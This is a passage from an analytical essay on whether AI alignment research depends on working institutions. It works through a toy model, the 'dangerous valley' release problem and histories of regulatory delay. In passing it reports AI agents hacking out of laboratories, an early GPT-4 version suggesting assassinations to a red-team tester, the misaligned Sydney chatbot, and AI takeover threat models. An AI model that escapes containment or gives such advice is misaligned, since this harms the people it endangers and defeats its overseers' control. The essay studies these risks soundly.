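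The best answer is that companies may do the work anyway. Critch gave research on learning people's preferences such a low score partly because companies already have strong reasons to build systems that understand their customers, so outside researchers would add little even if the result is necessary. Nisan doubted that the market would provide enough of this research. A product can pass internal review and avoid immediate lawsuits and still have faults that become catastrophic in a much more capable system. The agents that hacked their way out of laboratories this year suggest that commercial incentives have not yet solved the problem even in current systems.

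### What researchers believe and what they fund

Byrnes also disagreed that people who work on alignment generally think solving it would be enough. He asked Casper to name someone who thinks this, and tentatively suggested Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. He said practically every alignment researcher he could think of talks about governance and competitive races all the time. His examples of people who reject the view that solving alignment is enough included Eliezer Yudkowsky, Christiano, the philanthropist Holden Karnofsky, and most people with "alignment" in their job titles at Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

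Casper answered that he was less interested in what people say than in what they do, and that large parts of the AI safety community act as though alignment were enough. He included most people who study interpretability, deception by AI systems, or how to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors.

Byrnes then listed conduct:

- The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest organisations in the field, left technical alignment for governance.
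- Christiano's Alignment Research Center gave rise to METR, which measures what AI models can do.
- The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency was funding FlexHEG, a project on building safeguards into AI hardware.
- Open Philanthropy, a major funder, was probably spending as much on governance and outreach as on technical alignment, although Byrnes admitted that he did not know the ratio.
- 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, was in his estimate splitting its efforts about evenly between the two.

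He added that Casper's test was circular, because a community defined as people who work on interpretability and deception will necessarily turn out to work on those topics. Another commenter worked on technical safety because it was their comparative advantage, but gave almost all their donations to governance. They thought, without much confidence, that most technical safety researchers around Berkeley and San Francisco were in a similar position.

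Byrnes has the stronger argument about what researchers believe, since one can't infer a person's view of the whole problem from the part they work on. But this list is a weaker defence of the AI companies, Casper's narrower target, because most of the organisations on it are not companies. The exchange also leaves the main question open, because researchers can sincerely support good governance, and even fund it, while their plans still rely on institutions that can't do what those plans require.

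### Whether smarter systems will repair institutions

Another commenter on Casper's post thought that today's institutional problems would soon be obsolete. Once people can control or align powerful AI, the commenter argued, international coordination and institution-building will be very different. They doubted that a world with systems vastly more competent than humans would have the same difficulties as now, since most coordination problems seemed to them solvable with more intelligence. They expected the crucial period to last at most a few decades, after which people alive today would have little influence over the outcome.

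Casper thinks transformative technologies test societies through a series of developments rather than in one decisive period, so institutions can never rest. In the thread under his post, he suspected that the commenter was also assuming it was inevitable or desirable for ordinary institutions to lose control to some small regime. He thought this unlikely, and warned that people can easily use such beliefs to justify harmful actions.

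The commenter denied wanting any such thing, and Casper apologised for seeming to suggest it. The commenter claimed only that institutions would change, as they had with the internet and the spread of democracy, and cared whether future institutions made good decisions rather than whether the present ones survived.

A more modest version of this reply, that AI could help institutions adapt, is easier to believe. Christiano suggested in 2020 that aligned AI could help people negotiate and draft agreements, which would strengthen institutions without anybody taking over the world. The research organisation Forethought thinks near-term AI could make it much easier for groups to coordinate, find deals that benefit everyone and hold one another to account. A reader of its newsletter agreed with the direction but thought people underestimated the risks, particularly once AI replaces the institutions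 it was supposed to help.

Intelligence helps most when people all want the same deal but can't find it, or can't check that others are keeping to it. It helps less when one side wants no deal, as with the hacker in the October campaign and the owners of the hacked websites, whose interests conflicted. Better AI could help the police find that hacker, but it would also help the hacker hide, and the reply includes no reason to expect the police to gain more. Critch's objection about checking also applies, because people may be unable to judge whether the institutions a much smarter system proposes are good.

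Some of the harm also arrives well before the promised help, since the hacker did not need systems vastly more competent than humans. In a related discussion, one participant thought that if AI that could end humanity arrives less than about three years after AI that can greatly improve institutions, large institutional changes could not happen in time, even with AI's help. In that case, both the critics' plan and the optimists' plan would fail.

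### The remaining disagreements about facts

Some of the dispute is about values, such as how bad it would be for a small group to hold power. Much of it turns on matters of fact that evidence could help to settle:

- Would companies solve enough of the alignment problem without outside researchers? If they would, extra research adds little, even if alignment is indispensable.
- Does better alignment make released systems safer, or does it only bring the release forward? Christiano and Critch left this unresolved, partly because confidentiality agreements cover much of what companies know about their own release decisions.
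- Do governments go on serving people whose labour and taxes they no longer need? No country has yet been in that position, so the evidence will have to come from partial cases such as oil states.
- Will AI improve institutions before it overwhelms them, and by how many years?
- Can existing institutions restrain operators quickly enough with the powers and staff they have now? Governments have regulated dangerous industries before, so this question has the longest record to test it against.

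## How much governance the case for alignment needs

Critics who say that alignment research "assumes" working institutions may mean that researchers believe institutions will cope, that the research is worth less if institutions fail, or that the field divides its people and money as though institutions will cope. Any one of these can be true without the others. For example, a vaccine researcher can think the local health service is incapable of delivering vaccines, know that undelivered vaccines are useless, and still work full-time on vaccines.

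The critics have not shown that researchers believe institutions will cope. Byrnes's list of people who worry about governance is evidence against this claim, as is Christiano's comment on Critch's 2020 post, where he agreed that the legal system may not be up to the challenge.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimated that about 600 full-time workers were doing technical AI safety research and about 500 were doing non-technical work. A commenter warned that the second figure is probably too high, because it includes 25 staff at the commenter's own employer, where perhaps only a quarter of the work concerns the governance of very powerful AI. If the same were true of all the non-technical work, which is a guess, the 500 would fall to 125, and technical workers would outnumber governance workers by almost five to one. The 600 also includes people who do not work on narrow alignment.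 The field may put too little effort into governance, but these figures don't show that it ignores governance.

The critics are right that the value of alignment research depends on institutions, but the research can still be valuable when those institutions aren't good, just as a vaccine that reaches 40% of people still protects that 40%.

### A simple model

A small calculation shows how much governance is enough. Let *a* be the chance that powerful AI systems obey their operators. Let *g* be the chance that, if they do, institutions govern them tolerably well, so that things turn out acceptably. Let *w* be the chance of a good outcome if the systems do not obey. The overall chance of a good outcome is then

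P = *ag* + (1 − *a*)*w*.

The values here are invented for illustration, since nobody has measured these quantities. If *a* is 0.5, *g* is 0.4 and *w* is 0.05, then P is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.05, or 0.225. If alignment researchers raise *a* by 0.1, P rises by 0.035, to 0.26. If people working on institutions raise *g* by 0.1 instead, P rises by 0.05, to 0.275. In general, alignment work raises P by *g* − *w* for each unit it adds to *a*, and governance work raises P by *a* for each unit it adds to *g*.

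Alignment work therefore helps whenever *g* is greater than *w*. This can hold even if institutions fail more often than they succeed, as long as obedient systems under their control still turn out better than systems nobody can direct. To show that alignment research is worthless, critics would have to argue that *g* is no higher than *w*, which is a much stronger claim than that governments are slow or weak.

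The table keeps *a* at 0.5 and *w* at 0.05 and changes only the quality of governance.

| *g* | P | Gain from raising *a* by 0.1 | Gain from raising *g* by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.025 | −0.005 | 0.05 |
| 0.1 | 0.075 | 0.005 | 0.05 |
| 0.4 | 0.225 | 0.035 | 0.05 |
| 0.8 | 0.425 | 0.075 | 0.05 |

With no governance, alignment does slight harm because it removes a small chance of a good outcome. At a *g* of 0.1, alignment helps a little, but a step of governance work is worth ten times as much as a step of alignment work. Above a *g* of 0.55, the alignment step is worth more. The critics' advice to put institutions first therefore makes most sense where institutions are weakest, and improving those institutions would make alignment research more valuable.

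Neither kind of work is enough alone. Perfect obedience with institutions unchanged would raise P to 0.4, and perfect institutions with technical knowledge unchanged would raise it to 0.525. Equal steps in *a* and *g* may also take very different amounts of effort, so a researcher choosing what to work on needs to weigh the effort as well as the gains.

### Whether disobedient systems are dangerous

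The philosopher Inchul Yum argued in 2024 that aligning language agents (AI systems that use a language model to plan and act) probably makes the world less safe, because systems that are easy to control are easy for malicious people to use. Kirk-Giannini, in *Is Alignment Unsafe?*, replied that Yum had made the wrong comparison. Yum had weighed the benefits of well-aligned language models, such as better cancer detection, against harms such as more surveillance and cyberattacks. But better cancer detection and more surveillance are likely whether or not anyone solves alignment. The comparison should be between how safe the world would be with an alignment strategy and how safe it would be if AI research continued without one.

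The difference *g* − *w* expresses this comparison. Kirk-Giannini also noticed that Yum's list of harms left out a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI, although preventing one is the main reason for doing the research. Yum did argue that misaligned systems are often fairly harmless, giving examples such as translation software that mangles a name and an image generator that merges photographs bizarrely. If future failures are like that, *w* is high and the case for alignment is weak. With *w* at 0.3 and *g* still at 0.4, raising *a* by 0.1 adds only 0.01 to P.

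Kirk-Giannini answers that people who fear misalignment are worried about advanced agents that competently do something nobody intended, and that a mangled name is little evidence about such agents. This seems right, but it does not establish that *w* is close to zero. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take the risk of an AI takeover seriously and think it may vary with how a system works. A system with a limited goal, such as having fun tonight, has less use for enormous power than one that tries to maximise pleasure without limit. A system that acts on a collection of habits may seek power less than one that plans everything around a single goal. They stress that nobody has confirmed this in complex environments, and in reply to several such objections they argue that even these systems may find power useful.

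Two people who agree completely about the state of governments can therefore still disagree about alignment research because they disagree about rogue AI. Evidence about regulators can narrow the range for *g* but cannot determine *w*.

### When alignment weakens governance

So far the calculation has treated *a* and *g* as separate. The critics' best reply is that alignment may lower *g* by making misuse easier or by bringing powerful systems into use before institutions are ready.

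In the example, alignment research raises *a* from 0.5 to 0.6. If *g* fell from 0.4 to about 0.342, a drop of about 0.058 (15%), P would stay at 0.225 and the research would have no net benefit. A larger drop would make the research harmful. The margin is narrower if systems are already well aligned. If *a* starts at 0.8, a drop of 0.039 in *g* cancels the benefit. Anyone who shares Casper's view that alignment is probably good enough already therefore has more reason to worry about side effects.

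*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) strongly supports alignment work but describes several ways it could backfire. One is what the paper calls the bad principal problem, in which the operator wants to do harm. A totalitarian government might hesitate to rely on an unpredictable system for mass surveillance, but would have less reason to hesitate over a dependable one.

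The effect on misuse by customers depends on whether training favours the customer or the developer. For example, OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible and only afterwards to be harmless. A tester of the earlier version pretended to be a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, and the model suggested assassinating leaders in the field, gave names, and explained its choices. OpenAI never intended to release that version. If a developer is responsible, aligning a system with the developer can raise *g* by leaving regulators with less misuse to deal with.

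A technique can also lower *g* by hiding a problem. In 2023 Microsoft released a Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, that was blatantly misaligned. Guest and colleagues think Microsoft could have made it behave better with existing methods, but that it may have been good for the world that it didn't. The episode made many people aware of alignment problems without doing much damage, and the existing methods might not have worked on more capable systems. A well-behaved Sydney might have reassured the public too early.

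### The dangerous valley

Better alignment can also do harm when it leads a developer to release a system that is still too risky for everyone else. Guest and colleagues call this the dangerous valley problem. It arises because the developer gets much of the profit from a release but bears only part of the damage if something goes wrong.

Invented figures can illustrate the valley. Suppose releasing a system would earn its developer $1 billion and bring society, including the developer, $5 billion in benefits. A catastrophe would cost the developer $10 billion and society $1,000 billion. A self-interested developer will release the system once the chance of catastrophe falls below 10%, but society gains from the release only if the chance is below 0.5%.

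Now suppose the chance is 20%, so the developer keeps the system in the laboratory. A new alignment technique cuts the chance to 5%, and the developer releases the system. Society gains $5 billion but faces an expected loss of $50 billion, so it would have been better off without the technique. A technique that cut the chance to 0.2% would have been good for everyone, because the expected loss would be only $2 billion.

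In this example, governance has to include the power to refuse a release that the developer wants. Guest and colleagues suggest licences, which a government could withhold if a system posed more risk than society would accept. They also mention a "windfall clause", under which developers would share out profits above a very high level and so have less to gain from a risky release. If a regulator can reliably stop releases with a risk between 0.5% and 10%, the moderately good technique does no harm, and researchers can keep improving it until the system is safe enough.

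The paper concludes that the concerns it raises are manageable and that public support for alignment can be highly beneficial. Funders can already ask outside experts to scrutinise projects, and can favour research that reduces large risks over research that mainly makes products more useful, which companies will pay for anyway. One candidate is anomaly detection, which means noticing when a system starts to behave in a new way. But to deal with the valley and with bad principals, the paper relies mostly on licensing, control of large computing clusters, limits on publishing powerful models, and criminal penalties. Its conclusion therefore depends partly on governance capacity that critics say is missing.

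### What the model leaves out

The formula gives every bad outcome a value of 0, whether a rogue AI takes over or a criminal or dictator uses an obedient system to cause a disaster. If people could recover from half of the human-caused disasters, alignment would be worth more, because it would replace some permanent losses with temporary ones. Giving badly governed obedient systems a value of 0.2 instead of 0 raises the worth of each unit of *a* from 0.35 to 0.47. Someone who thinks a permanent tyranny would be worse than extinction should give these systems a negative value, and below about −0.58 alignment does more harm than good.

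Obedience is also a matter of degree. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that partial alignment could be enough to prevent a takeover but not enough for an elaborate plan of misuse. It could also leave both dangers in place, if a system follows instructions well enough to help with one catastrophic attack but not well enough to stay under control afterwards. They distinguish static alignment, in which a system's goals match its operator's current goals, from dynamic alignment, in which its goals change with the operator's. Dynamic alignment lowers the risk of losing control but permits more sophisticated misuse. They leave open which kind current training produces.

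Timing matters because *g* can change from year to year. Suppose institutions were learning fast enough to raise *g* by 0.02 a year. A drop of 0.058 would then equal about three years of learning, so an alignment technique that brought powerful AI forward by more than that would cancel its own benefit. If institutions were getting weaker, an earlier arrival would help. If Critch is right that reliability research mostly brings the release date forward, such research would hardly change *a*, although he was not asking people to fear it for that reason.

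Aligned AI might raise *g* as well as lower it. Christiano ranked research on making AI better at tasks that help guide society among the most important kinds of AI research apart from alignment. If the step that raised *a* by 0.1 also let institutions use AI well enough to raise *g* by 0.02, the gain would be 0.047, almost as much as from the governance step.

Governance can raise *a* too. Rules that slow a race between developers, require outside risk assessments or make companies liable for harm give developers reasons to build systems that obey, and a ban on releasing disobedient systems would give them a direct one. If raising *g* by 0.1 also raised *a* by 0.02, the gain would be 0.059 instead of 0.05. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect most such measures to reduce misuse and misalignment together, and they see this as a reason to give these measures more weight than narrow technical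 work. They add that institutions could do little about a sudden takeover once a sufficiently powerful hostile system was loose, but might still prevent a gradual one.

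## How long it took to regulate social media, derivatives and industrial chemicals

Governments took roughly 15 to 60 years to get from evidence of harm to an enforceable rule for social media, financial derivatives and industrial chemicals. Nobody can measure *g*, the chance that institutions would govern obedient AI systems tolerably well, but these cases give some indication of it. Whether AI regulation will take as long depends largely on what caused those delays.

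### The pacing gap

The pacing gap is the difference between how fast a technology changes and how fast the rules for it change. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) credits the idea to the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Lyria Bennett Moses. In 2011 Marchant argued that the gap was widening because technology was speeding up while legal institutions were slowing down. Legislatures take up only a few subjects each session and may not return to them for decades. Agencies have to produce more and more analysis before they can issue a rule, and courts look back to precedent.

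In 1958 the US Congress passed the Delaney Clause, which banned any food additive found to cause cancer in people or animals. Scientists soon realised that perhaps half of all chemicals cause cancer in laboratory animals at very high doses. Agencies tried to exempt trivial risks, but the courts ruled that only Congress could change the rule. Congress did not do so until 1996, when it exempted pesticide residues. The outdated rule was too strict, so a pacing gap does not always favour industry.

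According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the best AI systems improve noticeably from month to month, while major laws usually take years to draft, negotiate and put into effect. Some current rules depend on how much computing power a developer used to train a model. But developers can now also improve a model by giving it more computing power while it works on an answer, which a training threshold does not measure.

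In 1980 David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained why waiting and acting early both tend to go wrong. At first people know too little about a technology's harms to justify controlling it, and by the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that writers constantly cite this dilemma but ignore the rest of his work, which includes ways out of it. One of his suggestions was to keep several technical options open so that society does not come to depend on any one of them. By his reasoning, an industry with many small plants is easier to redirect than one with a few giant ones.

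*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law-review article, compares the dilemma with about 40 years of experience and concludes that the tension between knowledge and control is real but often manageable. Americans put millions of polluting cars on the road before regulators limited their emissions, but the controls did catch up. By one estimate, respiratory illness caused by US coal-fired power stations killed 23,600 people in 2004 and 13,200 in 2010, after regulators tightened the limits. According to the article, controls can catch up in this way only if the damage is neither sudden nor permanent. Casper's hope of second chances with AI depends on the same condition.

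### What the law already covers

Bennett Moses dislikes the picture of law as always lagging behind technology. In *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, Bennett Moses (2003) points out that the law already applies to everything people do, whatever tools they use. Killing someone with a newly invented device is murder, and the driver of the latest car still has to obey the rules of the road. Most inventions therefore require very little change in the law.

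Bennett Moses (2007) adds in a later article, *Recurring Dilemmas*, that the race metaphor treats law and technology as two objects, each at a measurable stage of progress. She replaces it with specific complaints. A new activity may need a law of its own, or it may be unclear how existing law applies to it. An old rule may cover too much or too little, or the reason for it may have disappeared.

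Courts can deal with some of these problems without a legislature. In 1955 an English court had to decide when a contract takes effect if someone accepts it by telex, a machine for sending typed messages. Acceptance by telephone took effect when the other side received it, while a different rule applied to letters. Telex messages were written, like letters, but arrived instantly, like calls, and the judges chose the telephone rule. Bennett Moses considers this kind of adaptation flexible, though slow and piecemeal.

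The October hacking campaign fits her account well, since the break-ins were already crimes and the difficulty lay in catching the hacker.

Dickinson (2026) goes much further in *Law Proofing the Future*, arguing that general law on fraud, injury and contracts can handle AI, and that laws aimed at a particular technology usually come out of panic. He traces such panics from the printing press to elevators and video games. He also expects the largest companies to shape any special rules in their own favour, a concern similar to Filan's about captured regulators. A slow legislature does sometimes spare people a bad law. But courts generally act after somebody has been harmed and sued, which makes them a poor defence against the extinction risks that worry Critch.

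### Four stages of delay

Splitting regulation into stages makes it easier to judge whether governments are slow. Officials have to recognise a harm, decide to act, write detailed rules and then enforce them. Response time runs from recognising the harm to having an enforceable rule, so it covers deciding and writing. It excludes the years before anyone noticed the harm, and any years in which officials have a rule but don't use it.

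*The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (2026), which is about AI in robots and other machines, similarly separates the lag before authorities observe a change from the lag before they respond. It adds a third lag, in adjusting to who gains and who loses. The paper proposes indicators for each, including reporting latency and institutional response time, but leaves testing them to future pilot projects.

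The stages matter because delays with different causes need different remedies. Hiring more scientists helps when officials don't know about a harm, but not when a law protects the industry from regulation. Delays can also come from corporate lobbying, laws that make rules very hard to write, or too few agency staff.

### Social media

Congress passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in 1996, eight years before Facebook existed. Under its central sentence, no online service "shall be treated as the publisher or speaker" of what someone else posts (Mondaq, *Can An Algorithm Commit A Tort?*). Courts read the sentence so broadly that it protected platforms people had used to fund terrorism or traffic human beings.

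Evidence that social media could harm individuals came early, and by 2008 officials plainly knew about some of the dangers. In October 2006 Megan Meier, a 13-year-old in Missouri, killed herself after receiving cruel messages on MySpace from a boy whom people in her neighbourhood had invented. Federal prosecutors charged an adult neighbour under a 1986 computer-crime law, but a judge eventually threw out her conviction. Missouri's legislators acted before that ruling, extending the state's harassment law to electronic messages in 2008, within a year of the story becoming national news. In January of that year, 49 state attorneys general had also reached an agreement with MySpace on protecting children.

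Outsiders knew much less about harm on a larger scale, partly because Facebook kept its research to itself. In 2018 United Nations investigators reported that Facebook had helped to spread hatred in Myanmar before and during the army's attacks on the Rohingya minority. In 2021 a former employee, Frances Haugen, leaked Facebook research suggesting that Instagram made some teenage girls feel worse about their bodies.

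The European Commission proposed the Digital Services Act in December 2020, and the Act became law in October 2022. It requires platforms with more than 45 million users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they create for society. Those duties took effect for the first large platforms in August 2023. In December 2023 the Commission opened a case against X, formerly Twitter, and two years later it fined the company €120 million, the first fine under the Act.

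Britain took longer. Ministers published their plan in April 2019, and Parliament passed the Online Safety Act in October 2023, under the fourth prime minister to hold office in that period. The regulator, Ofcom, then had to write codes of practice, so companies' first safety duties did not take effect until March 2025.

In the United States, Congress has passed only narrow laws on social media. A 2018 law removed Section 230's protection in some sex-trafficking cases, and a 2025 law requires platforms to take down sexual images published without consent. A broader children's safety bill passed the Senate by 91 votes to 3 in 2024, but the House never voted on it. Roll Call's *Kids online safety push clouded by House-Senate divide* (2026) described bipartisan bills that had stalled over a "duty of care", a legal obligation on platforms to take reasonable steps against harm.

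In late August 2026 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, settled with a group of states for $17 billion, according to Aaro's *State AGs Tell Congress $17B Meta Deal Didn't Go Far Enough* (2026). Roll Call's *Social media debate shaken up by Meta settlement* (2026) reported that campaigners in Congress saw the deal as a roadmap rather than the end of the matter, while privacy and free-speech advocates worried about where it might lead. Two months later, nearly every state attorney general was urging Congress to legislate.

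American courts have begun to narrow Section 230, the 1996 law, though not consistently. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that TikTok could be liable for what its algorithm recommended, because the recommendation might be the company's own conduct. Mondaq contrasts this with another appeals court's ruling, which protected Meta's recommendations and called any change "a question for Congress, not for judges". In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided that Section 230 is a defence against liability and does not stop people from suing. Mike Masnick, a critic of that decision, argues in Techdirt's *section 230* archive that the law was useful mainly because it got bad cases dismissed at the start.

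Congress may yet act. Democrats won both chambers in November and have promised to investigate technology companies. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), who are tracking those promises in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, think the states may move faster than Congress.

Ignorance explains some of the early delay, but since about 2018 the American delay has had more to do with the 1996 law and with politics. Platforms' trade groups lobbied against the children's bill. The American Civil Liberties Union, which feared censorship, did too, so some of the opposition came from disagreement about the remedy rather than from ignorance or financial interest.

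### Derivatives

A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower repays a loan. Traders buy and sell some derivatives on exchanges, where regulators can see prices and positions. By the 1990s banks were making a huge number of these contracts privately, or "over the counter", and no regulator could see the whole market.

Brooksley Born chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US agency that oversees exchange-traded derivatives. In May 1998 the agency asked in a published paper whether privately traded derivatives needed more rules on matters such as disclosure, record-keeping and capital. The Treasury secretary, the chairman of the Federal Reserve and the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission objected publicly the same day. They argued that merely asking could cast doubt on the legality of existing contracts.

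Four months later the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management, which held enormous derivative positions, nearly collapsed, and the Federal Reserve organised a private rescue of about $3.6 billion. Congress responded by barring the CFTC for about six months from making new rules for the private market, and Born left in 1999.

In December 2000, Congress passed the Commodity Futures Modernization Act, which exempted most private derivatives between large, sophisticated parties from regulation by the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. The face value of private derivatives outstanding worldwide grew from about $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to about $673 trillion in June 2008. In September 2008 the Federal Reserve had to lend $85 billion to the insurer AIG, which had sold protection against losses on mortgage investments and couldn't meet its obligations.

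The official inquiry called the 2000 Act a key turning point on the way to the crisis, but only its six Democratic appointees endorsed the report, and the four Republican appointees dissented. It is also impossible to know whether Born's project would have prevented anything, because she had published questions rather than rules, and the market in protection on mortgage investments hardly existed in 1998.

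Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act in July 2010, less than two years after the 2008 crash, and gave regulators about a year to write most of the derivatives rules. Many rules took much longer. Compulsory clearing, in which a central body stands between the two sides of a trade and covers the losses if one defaults, began in March 2013. The CFTC adopted limits on the size of speculative positions in 2011, lost a lawsuit over them in 2012, and completed a new version in October 2020. The SEC's rules for dealers in its part of the market took effect in late 2021. Five years after Dodd-Frank passed, regulators had finished less than two-thirds of the roughly 390 rules the whole Act required, according to the law firm Davis Polk.

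Delay had different causes before and after the 2008 crash. Before it, a regulator with the relevant expertise had asked the right question, but more powerful officials believed that large traders could protect themselves, the industry agreed, and Congress wrote that belief into law. After it, there was political will to regulate, but the CFTC was small. It asked for $308 million for 2012 and received $205 million, although Dodd-Frank had just made it responsible for a market many times the size of the one it already oversaw. Banks and traders also lobbied over the details of the new rules and sued when they lost.

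### Industrial chemicals

In the early 1960s, Rachel Carson drew public attention to how some synthetic chemicals build up in animals. A White House council proposed a law on industrial chemicals in 1971, and Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act in October 1976. The law let about 62,000 substances already on the market stay there without a safety review.

The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) could order a company to test one of these substances, but for most of them it first had to show some evidence of risk, which it often needed the tests to find. To restrict a substance, it had to prove an unreasonable risk and choose the "least burdensome" adequate remedy. By 2016 the EPA had required tests on only about 200 of the original chemicals and had restricted a handful.

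The EPA's attempt to ban asbestos shows how heavy its burden of proof was. Studies had linked asbestos to cancer in factory workers in 1955 and in insulation workers in 1964. The EPA began work on a ban in 1979 and issued it in 1989, after compiling a record of some 45,000 pages. In October 1991 a federal appeals court overturned most of the ban because the agency had not shown that milder measures would fail. Officials then had little reason to expect that they could ban a less notorious chemical, and for the next 25 years the EPA did not try to ban another existing chemical under the same power.

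Asbestos use in the United States nevertheless fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1973 to a few hundred tonnes a year by the early 2020s. Workplace limits, which began in 1971, contributed to the decline, as did a huge number of lawsuits by sick workers, which bankrupted dozens of companies. Dickinson's general law applied here, but only after a great many people had fallen ill.

Congress rewrote the chemicals law in June 2016, with support from both parties and much of the industry. Companies disliked the growing number of different state laws, which the reform restricted. The new version dropped the least-burdensome test, required the EPA to judge risks without considering costs, and set deadlines for reviewing existing chemicals. In March 2024 the agency banned chrysotile, the one form of asbestos that American companies still imported, though it gave some factories up to 12 years to stop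 using it. In 2025 the new administration told a court it would reconsider the ban, but dropped the plan within weeks.

The EPA's shortage of staff became easier to see once the law improved. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2023 that the EPA typically met the 90-day deadline for reviewing new chemicals less than 10% of the time.

Lack of knowledge explains very little of the delay in regulating asbestos after 1964. Manufacturers fought the rule banning it, but the design of the law was the main reason a well-documented carcinogen stayed on sale. The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 also let substances that nobody had tested stay on the market, so the public bore the risk of not knowing whether they were harmful.

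### The dates compared

The table lists the main dates in order of the four stages. The calculation at the bottom starts from the MySpace agreement, Born's paper and the 1964 asbestos study.

| | Social media | Private derivatives | Asbestos under chemicals law |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Recognising harm** | 2006: Megan Meier's death; 2008: states' agreement with MySpace; 2018: UN report on Myanmar | May 1998: Born's paper; September 1998: hedge fund rescue; September 2008: AIG rescue | 1955 and 1964: cancer studies |
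| **Deciding** | 1996: Section 230; October 2022: EU Act; October 2023: UK Act; December 2026: still no general US law | December 2000: exemption; July 2010: Dodd-Frank | October 1976: first Act; June 2016: reform |
| **Writing rules** | 2023–2025: Ofcom writes its main codes | July 2011: main deadline; October 2020: position limits | 1979–1989: first ban; 1991: court overturns most of it; March 2024: second ban |
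| **Enforcing** | August 2023: first EU duties; March 2025: first UK duties; December 2025: first EU fine | March 2013: compulsory clearing begins | From 2024: ban takes effect in steps |
| **Known harm to enforceable rule** | 15 years (EU), 17 (UK), 18 so far (US) | 15 years | 60 years |
| **Main causes of delay** | Legal design, lobbying and disputes over free speech; some early ignorance | Faith in markets, lobbying and legal design; later, too few staff | Legal design and lobbying; later, too few staff |

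These totals depend heavily on the starting date. Counting from the UN report on Myanmar, the EU took about five and a half years to regulate social media. Counting from the AIG rescue cuts the figure for derivatives to four and a half years. Critics of governments will prefer earlier starting dates than defenders will, and either choice can be reasonable because a danger can be recognized in different ways, through a warning, a single death or a worldwide crisis.

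Even the shorter delays are long for a technology that changes from month to month. These figures also cover only the time until the rules could be enforced, and the EU took another two years after its rules took effect to fine anyone.

### Which causes carry over to AI

Regulators face some of the same ignorance about AI. *Social Control of Technological Risks* lists AI among technologies so broad and loosely defined that people struggle to identify the risk or decide where to control it. It found that regulators had most trouble when the way a product caused harm was new, even if the product itself was old. Some AI harms, such as break-ins and fraud, are familiar, but regulators have never dealt with others, such as a capable system that pursues its own goals. Companies also hold much of the evidence about AI, as Facebook did about Instagram.

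Lobbying could easily delay AI regulation too, because AI companies are rich and governments want their investment. Lobbyists don't always oppose rules openly. For example, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) describes how tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil-fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. The paper argues that the first AI rules should make risks easier to find and study, and it sets out 15 goals for such rules. These rules would address both ignorance of the risks and the use of calls for evidence as a delaying tactic. But a request for evidence can also be sincere, and Dickinson's history of panics is a reason to make one.

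Of the causes of delay, legal design is the least likely to carry over to AI automatically. Section 230 protects a service from liability for what other people post, but a chatbot writes its own answers, so the protection may well not cover it. AI also has no equivalent of the 62,000 existing chemicals that the 1976 law exempted. But legislators can create such obstacles, for example by repeating the 1976 mistake and exempting every AI model already on the market. The 1996 internet law and the 2000 derivatives law both passed before the worst harms and mainly protected the industry, so an early law isn't necessarily a fast response to danger.

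Staff shortages will probably be worse for AI regulators than they were for earlier ones. The CFTC and the EPA fell behind even though they had decades of experience with their industries. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that some institutions struggle to build enough technical capacity even to engage with AI research. Governments also have to recruit from the same small group of experts as AI companies, which can pay far more.

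### When governments moved quickly

The three histories can't show how often governments are slow to regulate, because people remember these cases for the delay. By Bennett Moses's argument, the bias is even worse, since a technology that fits existing law causes no scandal and nobody writes its history. A fair test must also include cases where governments responded quickly.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act followed the collapse of the energy company Enron, which had hidden large debts from its investors and filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. The telecommunications company WorldCom admitted to a huge accounting fraud the following June. Five weeks later, President George W. Bush signed the act, which made chief executives certify their companies' accounts and created a board to oversee auditors. The final version had passed the House 423 to 3 and the Senate 99 to 0, less than eight months after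 Enron's bankruptcy. The harm was obvious, the companies' defenders had lost credibility, and an election was coming.

The SEC already existed and knew how company accounts worked, which made the new law easier to carry out. Even so, the law's most expensive requirement, an audit of each company's internal financial controls, did not apply to large companies until late 2004, and in 2010 Congress permanently exempted small ones.

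An agency that already has the necessary power can move faster still. On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, less than five months after another had crashed off Indonesia. China grounded the aircraft the next day and the United States on 13 March, and neither needed a new law. The US Federal Aviation Administration was among the last major regulators to act. Investigators later criticised how it had approved the aircraft, but regulators' existing power to ground it limited the damage from that failure.

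Aviation is also a favourable case. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes its safety partly to standardised equipment, competent operators and a widespread dread of accidents that leaves almost nobody opposed to strict rules. Few of these conditions hold for AI agents that anyone can rent or download.

Both of these quick responses came after disasters. The rules for recombinant DNA, which scientists make by joining genetic material from different organisms, took about three years and came before any known harm. Scientists raised concerns in 1973, and in July 1974 a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked colleagues to suspend the riskiest experiments. Researchers met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to work out precautions, and the US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in June 1976.

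Collingridge's dilemma would suggest that nobody could have justified controls so early, since experts disagreed about whether the danger was real. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the success to the government's strong control over the researchers. They were few, knew one another and depended on public grants, so the government could set conditions without a new law, and its example influenced privately funded laboratories too. The article also allows that the risk assessment may have been mostly ritual and everyone was lucky.

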